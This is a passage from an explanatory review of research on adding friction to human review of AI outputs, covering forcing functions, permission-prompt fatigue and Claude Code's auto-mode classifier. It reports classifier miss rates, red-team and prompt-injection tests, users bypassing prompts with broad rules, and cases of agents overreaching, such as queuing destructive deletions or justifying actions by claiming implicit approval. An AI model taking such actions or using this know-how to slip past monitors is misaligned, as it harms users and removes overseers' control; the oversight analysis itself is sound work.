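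Asking people to think more doesn't reliably help either. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who did the what-if exercise, which involved imagining a change and working out its consequences, accepted more faulty outputs than people who only had to identify an assumption. Looking for assumptions may be more useful because a faulty plan often rests on a wrong one.

A tool can also require physical effort without asking the user a question. In a small experiment, 19 software engineering students had to type out GitHub Copilot's suggestions by hand instead of accepting them with one key. They also saw AI comments on their code, and the editor highlighted any code they had pasted from the AI. Another 19 students used the ordinary version. The groups did not differ significantly in mental load, frustration, confidence or progress on the tasks. With so few participants, the experiment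 would probably have detected only a large effect, and it didn't measure how many errors the students caught.

Several students found the typing frustrating, and many overlooked the comments and highlighting. Some thought such features would be more useful for learning than for working quickly. The sessions lasted only 25 minutes. Typing out a suggestion makes people read it, but they can read it without asking whether the code is right.

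| Design | What it demands | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing functions (Buçinca and colleagues) | A click, an answer or a 30-second wait | Accepted less often | Possibly rejected slightly more often | General public |
| Finding assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | A judgement about the AI's reasons | Accepted less often than with the what-if exercise | No significant difference | People from various industries |
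| Error highlighting (MIT Sloan Management Review) | Looking into marked passages | Caught more often | Not reported | Research professionals |
| Second button (Collins and colleagues) | A click, after a reminder of scores | Not measured | Not measured | General public |
| Clarifying questions (Zheng and colleagues) | Two answers about preferences | Accepted more often | Accepted more often | General public |
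| Typing out Copilot's code | Typing | Not measured | Not measured | Software engineering students |

### Does friction have to point to the error?

The meal experiment shows that friction can work without pointing to a likely error. The click, the wait and the request for an answer were the same whether the AI was right or wrong, but people still caught more of its mistakes. This worked because they could find the right ingredient themselves, and the friction gave them a reason or an opportunity to do so before the AI's suggestion influenced them.

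This approach is less promising when people can't produce their own answer, as with the summary of a long contract. In such cases, they need to know where to look. The large gain in detecting omissions at Accenture fits this, because omissions are especially hard to find without help. But the researchers didn't test a forced pause or a general request to check carefully, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from showing people where to look.

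Friction that draws attention to the wrong place may be worse than none. The clarifying questions focused people on their preferences, but the errors were in the requirements. A designer could instead ask users about the requirements after the recommendation appears, for example by having them compare the delivery date with the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest a question of this kind but haven't tested it.

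Software has to estimate where an error is likely before it can prompt a reviewer to check the right detail. If it can detect that a delivery date misses a deadline, it should correct the recommendation itself. Friction aimed at a specific detail is therefore most useful when the software can flag the detail as doubtful but a person has to settle it.

### Would the benefits last?

All of these experiments were short. The one with meals took about 15 minutes, the one with clarifying questions about 17, and the one with AI plans about an hour. Participants in the Accenture experiment had almost three days but wrote only two summaries. None of the experiments included later sessions to test whether the effects lasted.

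The Accenture results hint that the benefit of highlighting might fade with repeated use. The difference it made to errors shrank from 31% in the first summary to 10% in the second. Participants may already have been paying less attention to the colours, or the second text may have contained errors that were easier to find without help.

There is also little evidence about experts. The Accenture participants were professionals doing a familiar kind of work, but the study tested highlighting, which is not a forcing function in the usual sense. Experts may gain more from having to decide before seeing the AI's answer, because their own answers are better. They may also gain less, if they already form an opinion before looking. An experienced radiologist might find a required first answer useful on an unusual scan but tedious on routine ones.

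## What does added friction cost, and how do people get around it?

A step that makes people stop and think takes time even when nothing is wrong. It can also discourage them from using a tool that would have helped, or lead them to a workaround that leaves them less protected than before. If they click through the step without looking, others may see the recorded approval and believe that somebody checked.

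### How much time do added steps take?

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs without a chatbot, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six chatbots that each had a different friction. One hid its answer unless the user held down four keys at once. Another replied only with questions. A third refused prompts of fewer than 20 words and kept its answers to about half the length of the prompt.

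People took 3.15 minutes on average to write a paragraph with the ordinary chatbot. All six frictions slowed them down, and the 20-word minimum added the most, at 3.41 minutes. On average, people also took longer with each friction than when they wrote without AI. They reported a heavier workload and more frustration with the frictions than with the ordinary chatbot.

In return for the extra time, participants remembered more of what they had written. On a later recall test, they scored 0.38 out of 1 for the paragraph written with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 for the one written with the chatbot that asked questions, and 0.88 for the one they wrote alone. So for 50 to 80 words on a topic that needs no research, a person who wants to stay involved might as well write without the chatbot. On a longer task, the AI might save enough time to make up for the friction. Chen and Gero didn't test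 whether any of the designs helped people catch errors.

An AI tool can still save some time when a small review step is added. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, doctors who had to review and confirm an AI's assessment decided 12% faster than doctors without the AI. The difference was only 10 seconds, which may not matter in a clinic.

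Sometimes the delay from added friction harms someone other than the user. *Planning for the Unexpected and Unintended Effects of mHealth Interventions* cites work by Strom and colleagues on an alert meant to prevent a harmful drug interaction. Because of the alert, doctors held back the drugs, and patients who needed them immediately didn't get them on time.

Estimates of what friction saves can also easily omit the time it takes. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a scheme in which an alert told doctors to phone the laboratory if they wanted to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned after only 3% of the alerts, and the scheme saved $183,586 in two years. That figure accounts for the laboratory staff's time but not the time doctors spent on the calls.

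### What does it cost to stop one dangerous command?

Suppose a permission prompt takes 10 seconds to answer and one prompt in 1,000 contains a dangerous command. Users then spend about 2.8 hours answering prompts for each dangerous command that appears. If they catch 13.6% of these commands, as Anthropic's testers did, they spend about 20 hours answering prompts for each one they stop. If they caught 60%, they would spend about 4.6 hours.

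| Catch rate | Hours of prompts per command stopped, if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous | If 1 in 10,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56 | 556 |
| 13.6% | 20 | 204 |
| 60% | 4.6 | 46 |

Rearranging the cost-benefit rule shows that reading the prompts saves time only if L, the loss from one missed command, is greater than c ÷ (p × d), the figure in the table. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a typical one takes five hours to repair, prompts with a 60% catch rate save about as much time as they take to read, while prompts with a 13.6% catch rate waste a net 15 hours for each dangerous command they stop. If a dangerous command instead destroys a 40-hour week of work, both are worthwhile at that rate, but neither is if only one command in 10,000 is dangerous.

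Real losses vary far more than this. The scale Anthropic used to grade harm runs from overwriting a scratch file to leaking a company's entire source code. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. It is well worth spending twenty hours clicking to prevent that, but it would be absurd to spend that long to save a scratch file.

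The time spent per command stopped also depends on how long people take over each prompt. At a 13.6% catch rate, people who read for 10 seconds spend about 20 hours on prompts for each command they stop, while people who click after one second spend only about 2 hours, so careless approval can look efficient. But slower reading can also save time. If 30 seconds of reading raised the catch rate to 60%, each command stopped would take about 14 hours.

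The calculation leaves out the time the agent spends waiting for the user. A prompt that takes 10 seconds to answer can hold up the work for an hour if it appears just after the user leaves for lunch.

### Do people get more done without the prompts?

Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't explain how it made the comparison, for example whether it compared these users with other people or with their own earlier work.

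If auto mode users were compared with other people, the two groups may have differed from the start. Auto mode was optional, and the people most likely to turn it on are those who already give agents a lot of work. Suppose they submitted 25 pull requests a month before auto mode existed, while their colleagues submitted 20. They would be 25% ahead even if auto mode made no difference. Comparing users with their own earlier work would avoid this problem, but the agents were also improving, and people may turn on auto mode just as a busy project begins.

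The time spent answering prompts is probably too short to explain the whole difference. Someone who answers 200 prompts a day at 10 seconds each spends 33 minutes on them, about 7% of an eight-hour day. Auto mode could still account for the rest by letting agents work while their users are away. An experiment that gave auto mode to randomly chosen teams could show whether it does. It would also need to measure the value of the pull requests, because 25 small changes may achieve less than 20 large ones and someone has to review every change.

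### How do users turn the prompts off?

Many users were already avoiding permission prompts before auto mode became the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking.

Such a rule can be sensible. A programmer who lets the agent run "npm test" no longer has to approve a command they would almost always approve. But many of the rules are much broader. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a program such as Python. That gives the agent almost as much freedom, because a Python script can delete files or send data over the internet. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The share of all active users with a very broad rule would be nearly half in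 the first case and about a quarter in the second.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either turned on the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines people who turned off prompts for one routine command with people who turned off all of them. 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, which is a clearer sign of lost protection. Some of those users may have been working on a spare machine where an agent could do little damage, but Anthropic doesn't report how many were.

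Workarounds like these can make a stricter safeguard less effective than a weaker one. Suppose everyone sees the prompts and catches 13.6% of dangerous commands. A designer then adds a step that raises the catch rate to 20% for people who keep the prompts on, but it annoys 40% of users so much that they turn them off. If those users face as many dangerous commands as everyone else and catch none, the overall catch rate falls to 12%.

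A rule that an irritated user writes to get through a harmless job will also still apply a month later, when the agent may be working on something valuable. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores the broadest rules because they would let commands skip the classifier as well, but those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### Getting past the thinking

People also get around friction meant to make them think rather than just click. The chatbot with the 20-word minimum had a check against repeated words, but one of Chen and Gero's participants got past it by adding long strings of single letters to ordinary requests. Another pasted the chatbot's earlier answers into new prompts. Both met the requirement without doing the intended thinking. Another participant, who had to write 100 words to get 50 back, called this "not a good trade-off".

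Other participants stayed involved as they adapted. When a chatbot gave only one sentence at a time, people sent an average of 6 prompts instead of 2, and some used them to work through a thesis, a claim and the evidence for it. More prompts can therefore mean that people are doing more of the planning themselves, or just that they are trying to make the chatbot work as it normally does.

*Flowcode* (Tseng, Seoror and colleagues, 2026) describes learners skipping the steps meant to make them think in a programming tool for beginners. The tool's chatbot was supposed to explain how to make a change, then supply code with blanks for the learner to fill in. In a workshop with seven students, the software also inserted this code into the editor and highlighted it. Students often scrolled past the explanation or went directly to editing the code. The chatbot sometimes made this easier by supplying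 code without blanks, and one student got complete code in response to 24 requests.

The researchers then removed the shortcuts, so students had to click to reveal each step of the explanation and transfer the code themselves, without a "copy" button. Eight of the nine students in a second study clicked through at least some of the steps. One said that without the button she read the code line by line.

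This is encouraging but weak evidence. Students can click "next step" as mechanically as they click "allow", and the researchers didn't test what the students had learned. The second study also had different students and much better instructions for the chatbot, so the added friction may not be what changed their behaviour.

### Do people give up on tools with more friction?

If an AI tool saves five minutes on a task and an added step takes one minute, a user who accepts the step still saves four minutes, while a user who stops using the tool saves none. Small frictions can reduce use in ways the designer didn't intend. Collins and colleagues found that people opened fewer AI answers even on a topic without the extra button, and people on compar:IA asked fewer follow-up questions after long waits.

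The diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) gives an idea of what people lose when they can't use AI tools. Knowledge workers went without language models for four days, and some dropped tasks or put them off until they could use the models again. Participants often underestimated how long the work would take without AI. One saw a possible benefit, expecting colleagues to talk to each other more if the restriction lasted a year. But losing a tool completely is much worse than answering an extra question, so the study can't show how many people a small friction would drive away.

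The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law may be more willing to accept friction, while consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. This is plausible, but the article gives no data for it.

Interviews suggest that doctors won't necessarily tolerate extra steps, even when the stakes are high. In *Physicians’ attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care*, German physicians called a substantial gain in effectiveness and efficiency a crucial condition for using AI every day. A check that used up the time saved would not meet that condition. Doctors may mind a step less if it matches how they already work. Many of those interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* preferred to make their own full assessment first, then use the AI's recommendation to question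 it. Software that hid its recommendation until they had decided would add very little to their work.

Hospital staff often can't stop using software their employer has chosen, so they override its warnings. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes an intensive care unit where the ordering system interrupted doctors with alerts about duplicate orders. Poor design and frequent false alarms seem to have led to many overrides, some by doctors who hadn't read the alert. These overrides wouldn't show up in a count of how many people still use the tool.

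Friction may even make AI more acceptable to the people it affects. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about imaginary consultations were wary of doctors who used AI for diagnosis, but not when the doctor made an independent assessment before looking at the AI's output.

The evidence on adoption is thin. None of these studies compared ordinary use of the same AI tool with and without an added step to see how many people kept using it. So it is unknown whether professionals in high-stakes work tolerate friction better than other people do.

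### What if the approval is recorded but nobody looked?

In a real workplace, each of the 910 dangerous commands that testers approved in Anthropic's experiment would have had a person's approval on record. Such records can lead an organisation to neglect its other protections. Suppose a company's agents propose ten dangerous commands a year, and each would take 20 hours to repair if it ran. A manager who thinks staff catch 90% of them expects to lose 20 hours a year, and turns down a backup system that would take 50 hours a year to run. If staff actually catch 13.6%, the company loses about 173 hours a year. The approval prompts have then done harm beyond the time they took, because without them the manager might have accepted the backup system. Switching the prompts off at least leaves no record suggesting that a person checked each command.

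A step that works at first can become a formality. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, the MIT researcher Gosline says that people get used to friction quickly and that organisations need to keep changing it. Redesigning and retesting the step takes more work, but without such tests, the organisation will keep collecting approvals after people have stopped reading what they approve.

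### When is more thinking worth the effort?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, has a different doubt about forcing functions. In a post on a statistics blog, she says she is disappointed when the solution to bad decisions turns out to be interrupting people. If a pause is enough to prevent a mistake, she reasons, the person probably wasn't deciding deliberately. She expects the harder problems to involve people who do think, but whose beliefs mislead them.

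In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and that overconfidence in their own information was a major reason. Requiring such people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's might not reduce their overconfidence.

More thought often improves a decision, so an experiment that finds an improvement from a forcing function hasn't shown that the improvement is worth the extra effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people already weigh the benefit against the effort. If they do, a designer who forces them to think more is overruling their judgement.

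If the 30-second wait in the experiment with photographs of meals worked as well as the three forcing functions did on average, then over 100 meals people would wait 50 minutes, follow about four fewer wrong suggestions and find the right ingredient about one more time. Few people would accept that wait for a lower-carbohydrate dinner, but a hospital might accept it to prevent four wrong prescriptions.

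Most experiments can't show whether participants' choices were sensible. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, examined 39 studies published between 2018 and 2021 that reported flaws in how people made decisions with AI. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best choice in at least one version of the task.

In one of their examples, a person decides whether to book a flight that might be late. Booking gains 0.5 points if the flight is on time and loses 1 point if it is late. Declining loses 0.5 points if the flight is on time and gains 0.8 if it is late. With these scores, booking is the better choice only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. Participants who don't know the scores might reasonably book whenever a delay seems less likely than not, and the researchers would then count some sensible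 choices as errors.

Pay raises a similar problem. In 14 of the 39 studies, participants' pay didn't depend on how good their answers were. They had little reason to check the AI's suggestions, so accepting them quickly may have been a sensible way to save effort rather than a failure to think. A forcing function could raise accuracy in such a study without benefiting the participants.

Hullman accepts that forcing functions, which ask people to stop and think, may work well compared with the alternatives. She also accepts that researchers should say so when an interruption, rather than the AI's explanation, caused the improvement. A comment under her post suggests using a simple interruption as the baseline that any more complicated aid has to beat.

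The economic objection is weaker when someone else bears the loss, such as when a developer doesn't read a command that deletes the company's database. The company can require more checking than the developer would choose, but the developer can write a rule that suppresses the approval prompt.

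## Is it better to make checking easier, or to ask people less often?

Added friction takes time on every output, including the many that are fine. A designer can avoid this by making each check quicker, so that more checks are worth doing, or by asking people to check only the outputs where a mistake is likely or would do a lot of damage.

### Explanations that take less work than the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested what happens when checking gets easier. They used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was right. The mazes were 10 squares wide (easy), 25 (medium) or 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

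Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. People who saw the route could therefore check the answer by following the line to see if it crossed a wall, without solving the maze themselves.

Among 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in the hard mazes but made no detectable difference in the easy or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium mazes too. They suggest it didn't help in the easy mazes because solving one takes about as little effort as following the highlighted route. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the easy mazes to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

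Another group got the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information as the line, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. In both medium and hard mazes, this group accepted more wrong suggestions than the group that saw the line, and about as many as the group that got no explanation.

In a small follow-up with hard mazes, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But software that can detect where a route crosses a wall could simply reject the wrong answer. The plain highlighted route is a better model for real tools, because it left people to judge whether the route was valid.

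Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied how much people could earn. The 114 participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In a final experiment, 76 people could give up part of a 100-credit payment to get an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for the highlighted route than for the written directions, so they seemed to know which one saved them work.

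This is the best evidence that people check more when checking takes less effort, because the researchers controlled the effort and measured overreliance directly. But every wrong answer came with a visible fault in its explanation, which is rare in tasks other than mazes. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says "maybe we need to build" explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task, because developers have few of them.

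Fok and Weld reached a similar conclusion in a review of earlier research. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the review as finding that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For example, a tool might accurately report which words led it to call a film review positive without giving the reader a quick way to check whether the review is positive.

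### Showing programmers what the code does

Programmers can run code to see what it does, which gives them an advantage over people who check summaries or medical notes. But this usually takes some work. To see the values a program calculates along the way, a programmer has to add instructions that print them, run the program and match each result to a line of code.

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tested an editor that always shows these values beside the code. They gave 17 people two tasks, each with five AI-written solutions to choose from. Eight people had the live display. One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text and, in a tie, return the pair that comes first alphabetically. None of the five solutions did this correctly.

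Three people without the display submitted code that handled ties wrongly, and didn't notice. Five of the eight people with the display spotted the problem because they could see two pairs with the same count. On the other task, three people without the display ran out of time before working out which solutions were right. All six failures were in the group without the display, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

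On that second task, people with the display had the list of solutions open 14% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. Those with the display read less but seem to have checked at least as well, which is another reason not to treat reading time as a measure of review.

Programmers can also check examples of what a program should do instead of reading its code. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) tested this with 15 programmers, most of them from universities. They had to find the one correct program among five. In one version, the software first showed them two examples, each with an input and a possible output, and asked whether each output was right. It then removed any program that contradicted their answers.

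People judged the programs correctly 84% of the time with this help and 40% without it. They also reported less mental load and took no longer overall. However, the researchers had made sure each example would rule out one or two of the wrong programs, so a tool that doesn't know which programs are wrong might choose less useful examples. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that the approved examples also remain as tests, which a team can rerun whenever the code changes, so one check by a person keeps catching errors.

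Explaining code in plain language has less direct support. *Ivie* (2024) describes a tool that puts short AI-written explanations directly beneath each part of a suggested line. After using it, 32 programmers answered 90.2% of questions about the code correctly, compared with 65.0% after using a chatbot beside the editor. The right answers mostly repeated the wording of the explanations, so people could score well by remembering it. The programmers didn't spend measurably more time looking at the code with the tool, although its designers had expected them to examine it more closely. The experiment didn't test whether they caught more errors.

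*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) did not find that splitting a change into smaller parts, as is often advised, helped reviewers find more bugs. In the experiment, 28 developers reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a game, with three planted bugs. Half saw a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code in one pull request, and the other half saw them in two. The group with one pull request found 20 of a possible 42 bugs and the group with two found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with two raised fewer false alarms (1 against 6), and both groups took about the same time. Splitting might help more with a change of 1,000 lines.

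A coding agent can also gather evidence for the reviewer. Many projects keep a file of standing rules for agents, such as which parts of the program may use the database. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that stops an agent from moving on until it has pointed to code and tests showing that it followed each relevant rule. Agents followed 80% of the rules with the tool and 51% without it, so a reviewer still can't assume that every rule has been met. Twelve people tried the tool and described how it changed their work, but the researchers didn't measure how many broken rules the participants caught.

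### Can an explanation make a wrong answer more convincing?

Buçinca and colleagues note that some studies suggest explanations may increase overreliance. In the experiment by Ferdowsi and colleagues, for example, one programmer chose a solution partly because of a comment in the code that it settled ties alphabetically, which the code did not do.

The experiment with examples also gives some reason to worry that people will accept wrong outputs. One program was supposed to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0, and everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed. When other participants had to supply the output themselves, half of them said 3. If the software had proposed 3, some people would probably have accepted it. In another task, however, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone who judged them rejected them.

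The maze results are also reassuring, because people didn't accept more wrong suggestions with the written directions than with no explanation. An explanation that is too much work to check may often have no effect.

It also matters where the explanation comes from. The values in a live display come from running the program, so they show what it did for that input. A comment or plain-language explanation is more text from a language model and may be wrong. Ivie's designers judged 97 of 100 sample explanations correct, but warn that a wrong one could lead a programmer to introduce a serious bug. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations* recommends giving users evidence they can check, but cautions that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with real users.

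The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because the agent might use them to justify a bad action, for example by saying that the user had implicitly approved it. In tests, the classifier did worse at catching overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the results of its commands. Human reviewers usually get the agent's explanation along with its work, but it might be better for them to look at the work first.

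### How auto mode sorts an agent's actions

Auto mode is the best-documented example of asking people less often. It handles each action in one of three ways:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has already allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can look over the changes later and restore an earlier version.
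3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes typed commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. Most actions pass at this stage. If it decides to block, the classifier reviews the action again, reasoning step by step, and may allow it. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

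Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Quick decision only | With the slower second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 overreaching ones, the classifier's quick decision alone would block 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one overreaching action. With the second look, the classifier would block 40 harmless actions and miss about two overreaching ones. Anthropic has in effect accepted about one more missed action to avoid 810 mistaken blocks.

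The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack it with invented cases. Anthropic reports that it then improved the classifier, cutting the share of these attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the classifier to known test cases. But the attacks were deliberately malicious, so the result is weaker evidence about well-meaning mistakes.

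Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode and Auto-review, the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, against prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent. Auto-review cut the share of successful attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the safeguards turned off. The Claude models were already hard to trick, so the test shows very little about how much protection auto mode added. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

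### What is left for people to check?

Auto mode allows edits inside the project on the assumption that somebody can review the code later. Many programmers already pay more attention to the code than to the actions they approve. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

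Asking people less often may be sensible if the action is harmless, such as reading an ordinary file. But a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so even a careful code review wouldn't reveal it. Auto mode has the classifier check such commands and leaves people to review the code. This division is reasonable if people do review it, but GitHub records suggest that many projects review agents' code lightly or not at all.

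Teams can also divide code review by risk. Meta's RADAR system, for example, approves the safest changes automatically and leaves the rest to people. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers said they required extra review for high-risk changes. But somebody, or some software, has to recognise the risk before the review starts. Size is an unreliable guide, because a one-line change to a payment system can do more damage than 500 lines of new help text.

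The developers in the survey also wanted mistakes to do less harm. When they were asked what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of their answers called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or actions that can be undone. In the cost-benefit rule, an undo button lowers L, the loss from a missed fault, so fewer actions need a check. Undo works well for an edited file, but not for a sent email.

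### Do people read rare requests more carefully?

Asking less often should make each request more likely to involve a dangerous action. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. If it sends the user 720 requests, the rate at which Codex would have asked in OpenAI's sample, and these cover all the dangerous actions, 1.4% of the requests involve one. If it asks only about actions blocked by a classifier with Anthropic's error rates, the user gets about 48 requests, and 17% of them involve a dangerous action. Research on visual search suggests that people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, so users might catch a larger share of the dangerous actions they see.

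The experiments on permission prompts offer less support for reducing the number of requests. In Yan's experiment, people who answered 10 requests did no better than people who answered 18. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts.

Careful reading also has limited value if the user sees only blocked actions. The user never sees the two dangerous actions that the classifier missed. The eight it caught are already blocked, so approving one can only reduce protection. The user can usefully release the 40 harmless actions that the classifier blocked by mistake, but Anthropic doesn't allow users to release blocked actions in the most serious cases, such as sending a company's code or passwords outside the company. To do that, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

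People who answer only a few requests a month also get little practice at reviewing them, and may not have followed what the agent was doing. Claude Code hands control back after repeated blocks, so the user has to step in just when something unusual is happening. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and a main purpose of auto mode is to free people for other tasks.

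Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. But in auto mode, Claude doesn't ask before taking an action that the classifier labels safe, so the user has to recognise beforehand that the job is risky and switch modes.

### Which approach catches more errors?

Which is better depends on how good the filter is and on what people do with the time they save. Suppose a reviewer has one hour for 100 outputs, five of which are faulty. As in the earlier example, two minutes of checking finds 60% of faults, and each extra minute finds fewer than the one before.

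| Approach | Outputs checked | Time for each | Faults caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 100 | 36 seconds | 1.2 |
| Check everything, with a tool that makes checking twice as fast | 100 | 36 seconds | 2.1 |
| Check 20 outputs chosen by a filter, including 4 of the faulty ones | 20 | 3 minutes | 3.0 |
| Use both the filter and the tool | 20 | 3 minutes | 3.7 |

The filter does better than the faster tool here because it picks out four of the five faulty outputs. If it picked out only two, the reviewer would catch 1.5 faults, fewer than with the faster tool. The filter has to pick out about 57% of the faulty outputs to match the tool.

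The filter also depends more than the faster tool does on people being willing to spend longer on each output. If the reviewer still spends only 36 seconds on each of the 20 outputs, they catch about one fault, fewer than if they had checked everything. A reviewer who uses the faster tool to finish in half the time still catches 1.2 faults. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer requests spent longer on each, but about 120 seconds in total instead of 144, so they put most, though not all, of the saved time into reading.

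Making checking easier is the safer choice when nobody has measured how many faults a filter misses. Once that is known, a filter can achieve more, especially if it also shows people why it picked an output. The error highlighting in the Accenture experiment both filtered the text and made it easier to check.

### How can an organisation tell whether people still check?

An organisation can plant errors in ordinary work and count how many of them reviewers catch. With code, someone has to make sure the planted bugs never reach the finished program.

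Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. In visual search, people were more willing to report rare targets after a short period of frequent targets with feedback. But rarity mainly affects how readily people report a target, not how well they can tell one from clutter, so planted errors might lead reviewers to reject more good work as well as more bad work. Experiments on AI output have used planted errors to measure review, not to test whether they improve it.

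Measuring one person's catch rate also takes a long time. If a company plants one dangerous command in every 200 prompts and a programmer answers 100 prompts a day, collecting 20 results takes 40 working days. A programmer who stops 12 of the 20 could have a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%, so combining a whole team's results makes more sense than ranking its members. Planting dangerous commands also works for testing an automatic reviewer, as in Apollo's tests of auto mode, and produces results much faster because software can review thousands of cases in a day.

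Rotating reviewers might help if people stop noticing problems in work they see every day. The app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues indirectly supports this, since people paid more attention to warnings after a day or more without any. But a new reviewer knows less about the code, and Wu and colleagues cite a study by Bacchelli and Bird in which reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes. Rotation could therefore make people more alert but also make checking harder. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much background knowledge the work requires.

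Another idea is to audit anyone who approves a long series of requests without refusing one. Such a streak is more suspicious when more requests deserve refusal. If 3% do, a perfect reviewer has about a 5% chance of approving 100 in a row. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance is about 90%, so the streak is almost no evidence of careless review. Claude Code users, however, reject 39% of plans. If every plan had that chance of rejection, someone would approve ten in a row less than 1% of the time.

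A reviewer who knows about the audits can also avoid them by occasionally refusing a harmless request. It is harder to avoid an audit in which approved items are picked at random and a second person checks them or the reviewer has to explain them, as Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI research. Such an audit requires a record of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.
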